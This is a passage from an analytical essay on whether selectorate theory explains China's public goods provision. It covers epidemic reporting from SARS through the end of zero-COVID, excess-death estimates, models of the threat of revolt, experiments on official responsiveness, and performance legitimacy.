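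China has had no famine since 1961, although it has not allowed a free press and its grain output per person has several times fallen by 5–10%. None of these falls was as large as the 15% drop in 1959, so famine was easier to avoid. The government also cut its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and kept it below 20% for the next two decades. That left villages with more grain when the government misjudged a harvest.

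## Epidemics: from the SARS cover-up to the end of zero-COVID

Epidemic control is a public good, because stopping a virus protects everyone it would have reached. It is also hard to replace with private rewards, because a leader can give supporters better hospital beds but not a reliable way to avoid an infection spreading through the capital. Even a ruler with a tiny coalition therefore has a reason to control epidemics. But as with famine relief, he needs early, honest reports. In both 2003 and 2020, those reports reached China's leaders late. They then kept COVID-19 deaths among the lowest in the world for almost three years, but roughly 0.7 to 1.9 million people died in the abrupt reopening that followed.

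### SARS, 2002–2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang described how officials handled the news in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). National and provincial experts completed a report on the disease in late January 2003, but it was marked "top secret", and for three days nobody with authority to open it was available. State secrets rules made any outbreak a secret until the Ministry of Health or a body it authorised announced it, so a doctor or journalist who warned the public risked prosecution.

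Text messages about a "deadly flu" pushed the province into disclosing 305 cases on 11 February. On 23 February its propaganda bureau stopped the reporting again, shortly before the national legislature met to install a new government. Beijing's city officials hid the scale of their outbreak from the party's central leaders and the public. The army, which ran 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals, withheld its figures from the health ministry until mid-April.

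On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said that Beijing had 12 cases, and on 9 April his deputy put the number at 22, according to the Hoover Institution. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at the elite 301 Hospital, knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals. He wrote to two television stations, which did not follow up, but Time magazine published his account.

Policy then changed within days. On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee warned officials against hiding cases. Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong, lost their posts on 20 April, and by the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. Local leaders who had kept quiet to protect their careers now sealed off villages and campuses for the same reason. Beijing had quarantined 18,000 people by 7 May. The last patients left hospital in August, after more than 5,300 infections and 349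 deaths in China.

The health ministry had known about SARS since January, and the 301 Hospital had admitted northern China's first patient on 2 March, but the leaders acted only after the World Health Organization (WHO) advised travellers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong and Jiang discredited the official count. Huang concludes that pressure at home and abroad moved them. But they had also been misinformed. When the cabinet declared SARS under control on 2 April, it relied on a ministry briefing. Jiang's letter both corrected the figures and made inaction more embarrassing, so the episode can't show which effect mattered more.

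### Why the new reporting system failed in Wuhan

After SARS, China built a system meant to stop local officials from holding back bad news. From 2004, hospitals could report cases online directly to the national disease control centre, the China CDC. In spring 2019 the centre's director, Gao Fu, said he was "very confident" nothing like SARS would happen again. That July the health authorities rehearsed their response to a new coronavirus arriving from abroad.

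Gao learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 30 December 2019 from social media. The political scientist Dali Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better*, explains that although the online system bypassed local officials, local disease control centres still answered to local health departments and governments. Officials in Wuhan and the surrounding province, Hubei, knew that the illness resembled SARS and tried to handle it themselves. They investigated or punished doctors who passed on warnings, including Ai Fen and Li Wenliang. The law also made delay easier, because a new disease did not trigger the statutory response until the central government had classified it, which it did on 20 January 2020.

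Besides the concealment, officials misjudged how the virus was spreading. By early January, they had clinical reports and several genetic sequences of the virus, and they had closed the seafood market they suspected as its source. But they put too much weight on infection from animals and too little on spread between people. As in 2003, some of the most useful evidence came from people whom local officials could not silence. In mid-January, visiting experts from Hong Kong and Taiwan asked pointed questions about particular patients, and Thailand and Japan found cases in travellers. This helped to change minds in Beijing.

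### How containment worked

The government locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020 and soon extended restrictions to the whole country. An outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each would normally infect three, for example, controls have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Testing finds the patients, tracing finds the people they may have infected, and isolation keeps both groups away from everyone else. Wuhan at first quarantined infected people at home and later moved them to temporary hospitals, where they could not infect their families. Neighbourhood committees controlled who entered and left housing compounds. The authorities later added "health codes", phone-based passes that used personal data to flag people as infection risks.

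Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Excess mortality in Wuhan city and other parts of China*, checked the results in death registers covering more than 300 million people. In the Wuhan districts they studied, the death rate in the first three months of 2020 was 56% higher than predicted. Outside Hubei it was 6% lower, a difference within the margin of error, and deaths from pneumonia were almost half the predicted number. Several of the researchers worked for the China CDC, but a count of all deaths includes COVID-19 deaths that doctors attributed to something else.

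Under its zero-COVID policy, the government responded to each new cluster of cases with mass testing and local lockdowns for almost three years. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* compares deaths from all causes in 2020 and 2021 with the number expected from earlier trends. A negative figure means that fewer people died than expected.

| Place | Excess deaths per 100,000 people per year, 2020–21 |
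|---|---|
| Australia | −37.6 |
| New Zealand | −9.3 |
| Taiwan | −5.9 |
| China | 0.6 |
| South Korea | 4.4 |
| Vietnam | 37.0 |
| Japan | 44.1 |
| World | 120.3 |
| United Kingdom | 126.8 |
| India | 152.5 |
| United States | 179.3 |
| Russia | 374.6 |

At the American rate, China would have had about 5 million excess deaths in those two years instead of about 18,000. The Chinese estimate depends partly on reported COVID-19 deaths, which may be incomplete, but the true rate would have to be 200 times the estimate to reach the world average. Estimates for other countries are uncertain too. A later study, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, puts Japan's excess deaths below zero.

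Coalition size does not explain the ranking. Australia, New Zealand, Taiwan and South Korea are democracies, and they did about as well as China or better. The United States, Britain and India did much worse, but so did Russia, an autocracy. Containing the virus therefore did not require a government like China's. China's result is still hard for selectorate theory to explain, because a government with a small coalition supplied an expensive public good about as well as almost any democracy.

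### Omicron and the missing preparation

The Omicron variant, which spread widely in China in 2022, was much faster-spreading than the original virus. If each patient would infect eight people instead of three, controls have to prevent more than seven-eighths of infections, instead of two-thirds, to shrink an outbreak. In spring 2022 the authorities locked down Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, for around two months. In some places they used "hard isolation", physically barring residents from leaving their buildings.

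The alternative was to make infection less deadly before letting the virus spread. China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but coverage was poor among the very old, who were most likely to die. China also used weaker vaccines than it could have. Before Omicron appeared, two doses of CoronaVac, a leading Chinese vaccine, were about 55% effective against death in people aged 80 and over, according to *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Chinese vaccines of this type worked less well against Omicron, yet the government allowed foreign mRNA vaccines only for expatriates.

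The state may have done so much to prevent infections and too little to prepare for them because failures of prevention were more visible. A new case appeared in the figures within a day or so, and everyone could see which city had failed. But leaving old people unvaccinated had no visible effect while the virus was contained. Successful containment also gave old people less reason to get vaccinated, because few of them had seen anyone fall ill.

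But vaccinations are as easy to count as infections, so the leadership could have set a strict target for people over 80. Instead, it treated low case numbers as proof of its success, and preparing seriously for reopening would have meant admitting that the virus would eventually spread. A clear measure therefore helps only if it tracks the right outcome. Counting cases made officials very good at keeping the virus out, but gave them little reason to prepare for when containment failed.

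### Why the policy ended in December 2022

On 27 and 28 November 2022, tens of thousands of people protested in major cities and on some 75 university campuses, according to Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* (2022). They called for freedom and an end to zero-COVID. The immediate trigger was a fire that killed ten people in an Ürümqi apartment block. Many protesters believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. Workers at an iPhone factory in Zhengzhou had already clashed with police. Pei (2022) notes that the police avoided mass arrests, preferring to identify and intimidate the protesters. On 7 December the government abandoned zero-COVID.

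The protests probably hastened the change but did not start it. The government had issued 20 guidelines relaxing some controls earlier in November. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a party newspaper, says the protests pushed the leadership to move faster. Beijing has never openly named the protests as a main reason for the change.

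The economic cost had been growing since the spring, so it alone can't explain why the policy ended the week it did. Loss of control over the virus fits the date better. An article in China Leadership Monitor cites the WHO's assessment that the virus was already spreading "intensively" because the controls could not stop it, and supports this with official Chinese case numbers from before the reopening.

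These explanations work together. It makes sense to continue a lockdown policy only while

sB > C,

where s is the chance that the controls will hold, B is the harm they would then prevent, and C is the economic and political cost of keeping them. Omicron reduced s, long lockdowns raised C, and the protests raised it further. Loss of control was probably the main reason. A government free to choose its date would hardly have reopened at the start of winter, with so many old people poorly protected. If the protests brought the end forward by even a few weeks, however, people with no say over who leads China had influenced an important decision, which the original selectorate theory does not allow for.

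### How many people died

About nine in ten people in mainland China caught the virus in the wave that followed. The China CDC reported roughly 81,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals between 9 December and 30 January, a count that excludes people who died at home. If those were all the deaths, the virus would have killed about one in every 16,000 people infected, which is not believable for an old and poorly protected population. China has not released national death records for the period, so researchers have had to estimate the toll indirectly.

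The best-known estimate, 1.87 million, comes from Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*. They began with two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin that publish an obituary for every current or retired employee who dies. Deaths at the Beijing universities were 403% above the expected number in December and 56% above it in January. The researchers then measured how much searches for words such as "funeral parlour" and "crematorium" had risen on Baidu, China's main search engine. They assumed that deaths and searches rose in the same proportion everywhere:

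rise in a province's deaths = rise in its searches × (rise in deaths at the universities ÷ rise in searches in their region).

Multiplying the estimated percentage rise in deaths by the number normally expected gives the excess. In Guangdong, for example, about 76,000 deaths would normally be expected among people aged 30 and over in the two months, so an estimated rise of 134% means about 102,000 extra deaths.

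The national figure thus depends on only 203 deaths at universities, and its margin of error runs from 0.71 to 4.43 million. The estimate could be too high because university staff are older than the general population, or too low because they are better off. Fung and colleagues reviewed it alongside three other national estimates.

| Method | Period and population | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
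| Funeral-related web searches | December–February, all ages | 0.71 million |
| Obituaries | December–January, city residents | 0.92 million |
| Survey asking about deaths in the family | December–January, whole country | 1.35 million |
| Obituaries and web searches | December–January, aged 30 and over | 1.87 million |

The studies disagree mainly about how many people actually died. Fung and colleagues instead explain the lowest figure by its high number of expected deaths, 2.2 million against 1.3 million in the highest. But the first number covers three months and the second covers two, so the monthly numbers are not far apart, at 0.73 and 0.65 million.

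As a partial check, official records from one Shanghai district show 20,990 deaths between 7 December and 23 February, 174% more than expected. Xiao and colleagues had estimated a 176% rise for Shanghai as a whole. The close match is partly luck, since the periods and age groups differ and the district's expected deaths come mostly from the zero-COVID years, when fewer people died than usual. Still, it suggests that their method was not badly wrong, at least for Shanghai. The national toll is more likely to be above a million than below it, because the survey suggests so and the estimate of 0.92 million leaves out the countryside.

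Even 1.87 million deaths would be about 1.3 per thousand people, compared with about 3.6 per thousand in the United States by the end of 2021, so zero-COVID still looks like a success by comparison. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023), whose web-search estimate is the lowest in the table, estimates that 1.48 million fewer people than normal died while the policy was in force. Subtracting the deaths after reopening leaves 767,000 lives saved. The baseline is an ordinary period before the pandemic, so the figure does not measure how many people an uncontrolled epidemic would have killed, or how many of those who died in the reopening would have survived with better preparation.

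### What the laws of 2025 changed

The government was slow to correct the legal weaknesses that the Wuhan outbreak had exposed. It published a draft revision of the infectious diseases law in October 2020, but the cabinet did not approve a version until July 2023. Yang argues that officials learned slowly while the party was committed to a strategy whose legitimacy depended on celebrating success. The state provided laboratories, equipment and hospital facilities sooner, because it could do so quickly and zero-COVID required them.

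The revised law took effect in September 2025. Before the revision, only national and provincial authorities could issue epidemic warnings under the law, according to *April 2025*, an issue of a newsletter on China's legislature (Changhao, 2025). County governments can now issue these warnings and start an emergency response. Local governments can also impose the strictest class of controls at once when they face a new or unexplained disease, which previously required a central government decision. Disease control agencies must issue health risk alerts to the public, according to China Daily's *Public health system to be enhanced* (2025).

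Hospitals must report an unexplained outbreak within two hours. The law protects people who lawfully report a disease, even if the report proves to be a false alarm, and bans anyone from interfering. A second law, on public health emergencies, followed in November 2025. It lets a county government skip a level when reporting if necessary, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). In February 2026 the national disease control agency announced rewards for the first people to report major outbreaks.

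These rules would have helped a doctor in Wuhan who wanted to alert the authorities, but they do less for one who wants to alert the public, because the power to issue official warnings still belongs to governments and their agencies. The emergency law also allows fines of up to 1,000 yuan for individuals who intentionally spread false information (Changhao, 2025, *September 2025*). That wording should protect people who make honest mistakes, but in 2020 officials accused doctors of spreading rumours when the doctors were largely right.

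Yang expects China to handle its next new epidemic better than it handled the outbreak in Wuhan, especially after the first weeks. The beginning remains the hardest part because a county leader may still fear for his career if he warns people, even though he no longer needs permission to do so.

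## Fear of unrest and responsiveness to the public

In the original selectorate theory, people outside the selectorate can't overthrow a ruler. Yet China's leaders have reason to worry about them. In 2022, for example, protests helped hasten the end of zero-COVID. Perhaps the party-state provides public goods because people whose support it doesn't need could still revolt. A version of selectorate theory that included this danger might predict far more public goods than the original does. If it did, the fourth premise would be false.

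### The revolution constraint

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that the main limit on an undemocratic elite is the danger that the people it excludes will take power. The excluded have no formal say, but they are the majority and could win if they acted together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this limit the revolution constraint, and Gallagher and Hanson use it to explain China.

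A simple version of the constraint needs only two numbers. Suppose an elite takes a share θ of national income, and a revolution would destroy a fraction μ of that income and leave the rest to everyone else. The public gains from revolt if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, or

θ > μ.

If the elite takes 60% of national income and a revolution would destroy 45%, the public would have 55% of the original income after a revolt instead of 40%. The elite can prevent a revolt by giving up 15% of national income. If a revolution would destroy 60% or more, the elite needn't give up anything. The condition for revolt doesn't depend on the number of people in the elite, so a ruling group of 24 would have to concede as much as one of 24,000.

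The elite could also repress the public or share power with it. Li and Gilli note that repression is expensive and may fail, while concessions may not satisfy people who expect the ruler to withdraw them once the danger has passed. Infrastructure may be more convincing, since a government can stop a cash payment more easily than it can take back a road.

### Why a frightened ruler might cut public goods

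When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added revolt to selectorate theory, they assumed that public goods affect it in two opposite ways. Public goods make people more content with the ruler, but they also help a revolt succeed, because people who can meet and read the news find it easier to organise. In a simplified form of their model, people revolt if

ρ(g) × [B − A(g)] > k.

Here g is the amount of public goods, ρ(g) is the chance that a revolt succeeds, B is the value of life after a successful revolution, A(g) is the value of life under the present ruler, and k is the cost of taking part. More public goods make a revolt more likely to succeed, but they shrink the gain from success, B − A(g).

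Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level of public goods, g, runs from 0 to 1, that a revolution's chance of success equals g, and that the gain from it is 10(1 − g). People revolt when the chance of success times the gain exceeds what they expect to lose by taking part. If that loss is 1.6, they revolt whenever g is between 0.2 and 0.8. A ruler who provides 0.4 therefore faces a revolt, which he can prevent either by cutting public goods to 0.2, so that people are unable to organise, or by raising them to 0.8, so that people no longer want to revolt.

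Whether a ruler who fears revolt cuts or expands public goods depends on the size of his coalition. Cutting them shrinks the economy and his tax revenue. But it also makes private goods a larger part of his supporters' rewards, so they have more to lose by deserting him and he can pay them less. This works well with a few supporters but becomes too expensive with many. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, a ruler with fewer than 39 supporters faces no threat of revolt, because he provides too little for anyone to organise. With 39 to 494 supporters he cuts public goods, and with 494 to 662 he expands them. Above 662, people are satisfied with what they already get. The exact thresholds depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but the theory implies that a Chinese leader with a small coalition who feared revolt should have cut schools and clinics.

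A ruler's incentive to cut public goods also depends on where the government gets its money. Oil and foreign aid bring in revenue whether or not the population is productive, so a ruler with plenty of either loses little by cutting. China's government depends mainly on a working population for revenue, so it would lose more. In the model's simulations, having less oil or aid typically narrows the range of coalition sizes for which cutting is best. This somewhat helps the theory explain China's provision of public goods.

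Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They counted the threat of revolution as growing if demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had together become more common over five years. Where the threat was growing and the coalition was as small as possible, extra oil exports or aid worth 10% of GDP was followed five years later by a fall in public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The extra exports or aid had no significant effect where the coalition was largest.

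But the public goods in this test were civil liberties, radios, general strikes (as a sign of free assembly) and the publication of tax figures. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith left out goods such as public health, arguing that these do little to help people organise. The test therefore supports the claim that threatened rulers with small coalitions restrict freedom, especially if they have oil or aid, but it does not show that they cut services such as public health.

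### Clinics without newspapers

Gallagher and Hanson object that even the amended model rules out China's combination of public services and repression. The governments of South Korea and Taiwan had chosen the same combination earlier, repressing workers while investing in schools, roads and industry. Both faced possible invasion as well as rebellion, and had few natural resources to live on if their economies failed.

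China's clearest case came between 1997 and 2001, when state-owned firms laid off over 30 million people. Many observers expected serious unrest from workers who had been promised jobs for life. The government expanded dibao, unemployment insurance and pension funds. When workers went on strike, officials often paid their overdue wages and pensions and arrested the organisers. Gallagher and Hanson found only a handful of protests that united workers from different workplaces, and none that crossed regional boundaries.

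The amended model needed a distinction that Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) had already drawn in *Development and Democracy*, between coordination goods and public goods such as transport, health care and primary schools. They list political rights, broader human rights, a free press and accessible higher education as coordination goods, which help opponents organise but matter relatively little for economic growth. An autocrat who withholds only these can have growth without giving his opponents much help.

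The evidence comes from about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. Autocratic governments that allowed a free press and civil liberties were about 15–20% less likely to survive another year, while those that provided other public goods were as likely or more likely to survive. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a government that is already failing may lose control of the press before it loses power. China is also an awkward fit for one item on the list, higher education, which it has greatly expanded since the late 1990s, though under party supervision.

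Separating the two kinds of goods changes the result in the invented example. Suppose that only coordination goods affect a revolt's chance of success, and that ordinary public goods reduce the gain from it. If a revolt has a 40% chance of success, the ruler must provide ordinary goods at a level of 0.6 to prevent it. If censorship lowers the chance to 20%, he needs to provide only 0.2, and at 16% or less he needs to provide none.

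Under this distinction, a ruler can combine clinics with censorship, but effective censorship can also replace clinics. China's government has expanded public services while keeping tight control of the public. If fear of revolt were the only reason for its public spending, better control should have let it spend less. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs suggest a possible reason for the expansion, which is that growth gives more people the time, education and money to take part in politics. A government may then need more concessions and more control to stay as safe as it was.

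Accounting for the threat of unrest reconciles selectorate theory with China's case, but gives up the theory's original prediction. A small coalition now implies few public goods only where the people outside it pose little danger or the ruler can control them cheaply. Gallagher and Hanson point out that the 2005 article explains the Chinese regime's success without mentioning the selectorate or the winning coalition. Coalition size may still determine how leaders reward insiders and how long they last, but that doesn't explain China's railways and health insurance.

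The distinction also doesn't explain why so few autocracies have done as well as China. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs observe that Cuba's leaders took no political risk by improving health care, and North Korea's leaders took little risk by teaching almost everyone to read. Any autocrat could try the same strategy, yet many have let their economies collapse. Gallagher and Hanson suspect that many try it but few have the institutions it requires. In China, neighbourhood committees, official trade unions and party cells in workplaces both deliver benefits and watch for trouble.

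### When the threat of revolt disciplines a leader

Gilli and Li (2012) reach a more hopeful conclusion about revolt than Bueno de Mesquita and Smith. In Gilli and Li's model, the threat of revolt can make a leader behave well however small the selectorate is. The players are a leader, the insiders who can remove him, and the citizens. The leader chooses either a policy that benefits everyone or one that benefits only himself. In one version, which Li and Gilli (2011) work through, the citizens see the result and decide whether to revolt before the insiders decide whether to keep the leader.

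The outcome depends on how much a revolution would destroy. In this made-up example, the insiders hold wealth worth 100 per citizen. A good policy is worth 30 to each citizen and a bad one nothing. The insiders are so few and so well paid that they would never remove the leader, and the example leaves out later rounds.

| Wealth a revolt would destroy | Left for each citizen | Citizens' response to a good policy | Citizens' response to a bad policy | What a selfish leader does |
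|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Revolt | Revolt | Takes what he can |
| 80 | 20 | Accept | Revolt | Chooses the good policy |
| 100 | 0 | Accept | Accept | Chooses the bad policy |

If a revolt would destroy little, citizens would rather seize the wealth than live under even a good policy. The leader will fall whatever he does, so he steals while he can. Gilli and Li call this a failed state. If a revolt would destroy everything, citizens tolerate any policy. The threat of revolt restrains the leader only when revolt is destructive enough that citizens accept a good policy but not so destructive that they accept a bad one.

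Li and Gilli believe China was in this middle range after the protests of 1989. The party then pushed through reforms that hurt its insiders, such as making the army give up its businesses and privatising many state firms. Li and Gilli quote Deng Xiaoping's remark that the need for stability "trumps everything", and cite Susan Shirk's account of leaders who thought the economy had to grow by at least 7% a year to prevent labour unrest. That is good evidence that the leadership linked growth to its own survival. The 7% figure was too high, since growth has slowed to about 5% without a revolt.

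The model's main weakness is that it treats the citizens as one player who makes one decision. Real citizens have to find out what others intend to do, which is harder when the government restricts coordination goods, and each would rather let someone else take the risk. A government that restricts these goods well enough moves its citizens from the second row of the table to the third, where fear of revolt no longer disciplines leaders. Gilli and Li's explanation of China therefore holds only if the party's controls are weaker than they look, or if its leaders fear that they are.

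### How much unrest there has been

China has no reliable official series on protests. Li and Gilli collected figures from several sources for "mass incidents", a category that runs from small sit-ins to strikes and riots. The number rose from 8,700 in 1993 to 32,000 in 1999, about 74,000 in 2004 and 180,000 in 2010. Some of the increase may be due to differences in how the sources counted incidents.

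These incidents were mostly small. About 3.76 million people, or 0.3% of the population, took part in 2004, an average of around 50 per incident. A protest by 50 people over unpaid wages does not threaten the party by itself. But the leadership had seen protests spread across the country in 1989, and it could not be sure which small ones would grow. The figures make its fear understandable, at least up to 2010, but they do not show that a revolution was close.

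### How officials respond to complaints

Experiments can test more directly whether officials respond to discontent. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu posted a request for help in getting dibao on the websites of 2,103 county governments, almost three-quarters of all counties. The request came from a fictional man who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and that he had a sick mother and a son at school. The researchers randomly assigned each county to receive the request alone or with one of three added statements. In one, the man said that others around him had the same problem and would see what they could do together. In another, he threatened to report the matter to higher officials. In the third, he said he was a loyal, long-standing party member.

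| Statement added | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | 32% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36% | 25% |

Both threats clearly increased replies. The hint of collective action was so mild that most people who commented on the design expected it to have no effect, yet it was the only threat that clearly increased public replies. A public reply can reassure everyone who shares a grievance, while an official who fears his superiors would rather settle the matter quietly. Officials also gave more detailed information to the man who hinted at collective action.

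The claim of party loyalty had no statistically significant effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the regime's core supporters may be a much smaller group than loyal party members, which is further evidence that the winning coalition is not half the party. But the estimate is imprecise. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 2 percentage points to a gain of 10, and the claim did help in counties with active forums.

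Because the researchers assigned the statements at random, the experiment shows that hints of protest caused more replies, but it can't show why. County officials may fear that unrest will hurt their careers, in which case they are answering to their superiors and only indirectly to the public. Or they may dislike protests because protests create work for them and disrupt opportunities for corruption. In either case, the experiment measures how worried county officials are, while the central government decides whether to have a national dibao programme.

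Research on censorship suggests that the central government also fears unrest. According to Chen and colleagues, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors targeted discussion of collective action under way, not criticism of the regime. That is close to what Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would predict, except that the censors suppressed some kinds of political speech and tolerated others. Posts that help people gather are dangerous to the government, but it can learn from complaints what is going wrong. The research dates from 2013 and 2014, early in Xi's rule, and censors may be less tolerant of criticism now.

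Officials also help people who pose no threat. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sent 1,225 letters to the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online service run by city governments, during 2012 and 2013. The letters asked about poverty relief, the minimum wage, business taxes and starting a business. Cities gave useful answers to 532, or 43%. A recent graduate who wants to start a business is unlikely to riot, but letters from such a graduate received useful answers 45% of the time, about the same as letters from a migrant worker.

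Distelhorst and Hou explain this by the government's need for information. Letters show officials which services are failing and where disputes are building up, but people will stop writing if nobody answers. Of 100 letters that city governments had published, 34% were about access to benefits such as pensions and health insurance, the most common subject. Another 23% were about infrastructure, including heating and unlit roads. Only 4% reported corruption, though officials probably kept many of those letters off their websites. A system like this could have given Mao's government a great deal of information in 1959 if people had dared to write honestly.

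Cities with more strikes gave more useful answers, and so did cities where farming made up less of the economy. A city's revenue made no difference once the researchers accounted for these factors. The link with strikes fits the fear of unrest, but it also fits the need for information, because people in disputes have more to write about. Strikes and industry were not spread randomly across cities, so other differences between the cities could explain the pattern.

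### From answering letters to building clinics

The 43% reply rate is higher than those Distelhorst and Hou list from similar studies in democracies, which were 42% for American state legislators asked about unemployment benefits, 33% for Italian bureaucrats and 22% for South African councillors. These rates are hard to compare because the offices received different questions and a Chinese city government has far more staff than a state legislator. A high reply rate also may not mean that officials answer to the public. In Taiwan, a democracy, elected local officials reply less often and less well than appointed ones, according to *Direct Election, Bureaucratic Appointment and Local Government Responsiveness in Taiwan*.

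Answering a citizen also costs the state little. A clerk can explain the rules for dibao in a few minutes, whereas residents' health insurance costs the state hundreds of billions of yuan a year. Zhang (2021), in *Responses and Replies*, found that Chinese officials were less likely to give a substantive response when a demand took more effort to satisfy. Because the people in the two experiments were invented, no official had to decide whether to pay them. The experiments show that officials are attentive to the public and especially to possible protest. They are weak evidence that the same motives lead the state to spend on a large scale.

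Fear of protest might even lead officials to provide private benefits instead of public goods. A county does this when it helps the applicant who hints at trouble and ignores the one who doesn't, as do officials who pay overdue wages only to strikers. Buying off the few people who protest costs much less than improving services for everyone, so it should be the better choice as long as grievances stay local. It becomes risky when other people learn that protesting gets results. A national programme makes most sense when too many people share a grievance for the government to deal with them separately, as after the layoffs of the late 1990s.

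Budgets are therefore better evidence than letters. In *What is the Nature of Authoritarian Regimes?*, MacDonald studied transfers between levels of government and spending on schools and health care from 2002 to 2011. His theory of "responsive authoritarianism" predicts that an autocracy will serve the public better when its legitimacy is low but its leaders expect to rule for a long time. Unrest had spread through cities and villages in the 1990s, and in 2002 a new leadership under Hu Jintao promised to do more for education and health. MacDonald finds that the money did move in that direction. The timing fits an explanation based on unrest, but the economy was also growing very fast, and a government with more revenue might have spent more on schools anyway.

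If the party-state spends to prevent revolt, it should favour the people who could most easily organise one. Workers in large factories and crowded cities can gather more quickly than farmers, who are scattered. This would explain why city workers have much better pensions than farmers, which the original theory could not. But the same reasoning makes the anti-poverty campaign after 2013 harder to understand, because it helped poor villagers, who were among the people least able to threaten Beijing.

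## Performance legitimacy

Performance legitimacy is public acceptance of a government's right to rule because of the results it delivers. If China's leaders depend on it, they have a reason to provide public goods even to people who can neither vote them out nor organise a revolt. The party may have made ending rural poverty a national campaign so that the rest of the country would see it succeed.

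### How legitimacy differs from fear of unrest

Legitimacy concerns whether people think the government has a right to rule, whereas fear of unrest concerns whether they could act against it. Two countries could both go years without protests. In the first, almost everyone is content with the government, and people can meet and publish freely, so they could overthrow it if they wanted to. In the second, almost everyone is angry, but every workplace has informers and nobody dares to speak.

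A government that people accept for its results and one that relies on its police can look equally secure from outside. If the police in both countries stopped working for a month, only the second government would fall. If both economies collapsed, the first would be in danger, while the second would be about as safe as before. The first therefore has to keep delivering results, whereas the second can spend the money on informers.

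Performance legitimacy and the revolution constraint overlap in practice. If leaders care about approval only because angry people may revolt, legitimacy is just part of the revolution constraint. It is a separate explanation only if approval also helps a ruler who faces no revolt. Approval probably does help such a ruler, since people who accept a government need less policing to pay their taxes and follow its rules. The sociologist Zhao Dingxin (2012), in *當今中國會不會發生革命？* ("Could a revolution happen in China today?"), counts officials among the people whose acceptance a state needs, and suggests that decent officials feel ashamed when an unpopular state represses its critics.

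### Zhao's argument

Zhao distinguishes three reasons people accept a state's right to rule. Ideological legitimacy comes from values the public shares, and procedural legitimacy from an accepted way of choosing leaders, such as elections. Performance legitimacy comes from providing public goods. Every state relies on some mix of the three. Zhao still uses this scheme in *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026).

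Any state has to keep order and defend its borders, or it will collapse. Zhao therefore reserves the term "performance legitimacy" for leaders who go further and pursue results to justify their rule. They can do this by promoting economic growth, presenting officials as moral examples, or stirring up nationalism.

Zhao argues that performance is the most important basis of the Chinese leaders' rule, and perhaps the only one. Communism promised a better material world, and people could see that it had not arrived. The leaders also weren't chosen by a procedure that most people recognise.

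A government that bases its legitimacy on performance is vulnerable because no economy keeps growing fast forever, and people who get what the government promised soon expect more. In a 2009 article quoted in The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy*, Zhao called this kind of legitimacy "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises". When the government breaks those promises, people have no other reason to accept the system.

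Elections protect a system from this danger by separating it from the people in office. Richard Nixon's presidency ended in disgrace after Watergate, but Americans did not conclude that the presidency should be abolished. Voters can also wait for the next election instead of joining a revolution. Zhao adds that elections stabilise a country only if the competing parties share basic values, which the Nazis and Communists of Weimar Germany did not share with their opponents. China's rulers could therefore have held elections safely while most people believed in communism, but now an election might end party rule.

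The argument may understate the party's sources of legitimacy other than performance. A guest in Lizzi Lee's *Xi Jinping's search for legitimacy* describes Xi's programme of "ruling the country according to law" as an attempt to find another source of legitimacy for when the economy slows. People may accept a decision they dislike if officials seem to have followed written rules.

Zhao and Hongxing Yang argue that dependence on results can also make a government better at correcting its mistakes. Their paper, *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle*, attributes China's growth partly to the state's capacity to change course when a policy has bad side effects. The late end of zero-COVID shows that this capacity has limits.

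### Whether better services raise approval

The longest independent series of surveys on satisfaction with the Chinese government comes from Harvard's Ash Center. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports on eight rounds between 2003 and 2016, in which a Chinese polling firm interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face. The table gives the share who were fairly or very satisfied with each level of government.

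| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86% | 96% | 93% |
| Provincial | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| County | 52% | 75% | 74% |
| Township | 44% | 62% | 70% |

Satisfaction rose most where services had improved most. The share of surveyed villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32% in 2005 to 83% in 2011. Between 2003 and 2016, poorer rural people raised their rating of township government by 0.76 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.42 for richer rural people. Satisfaction was also higher where local governments spent a larger share of their budgets on education, health and welfare, where roads were better, and where the income gap between city and countryside was smaller. After Cunningham and colleagues controlled for these three conditions, most of the difference between rich and poor respondents disappeared.

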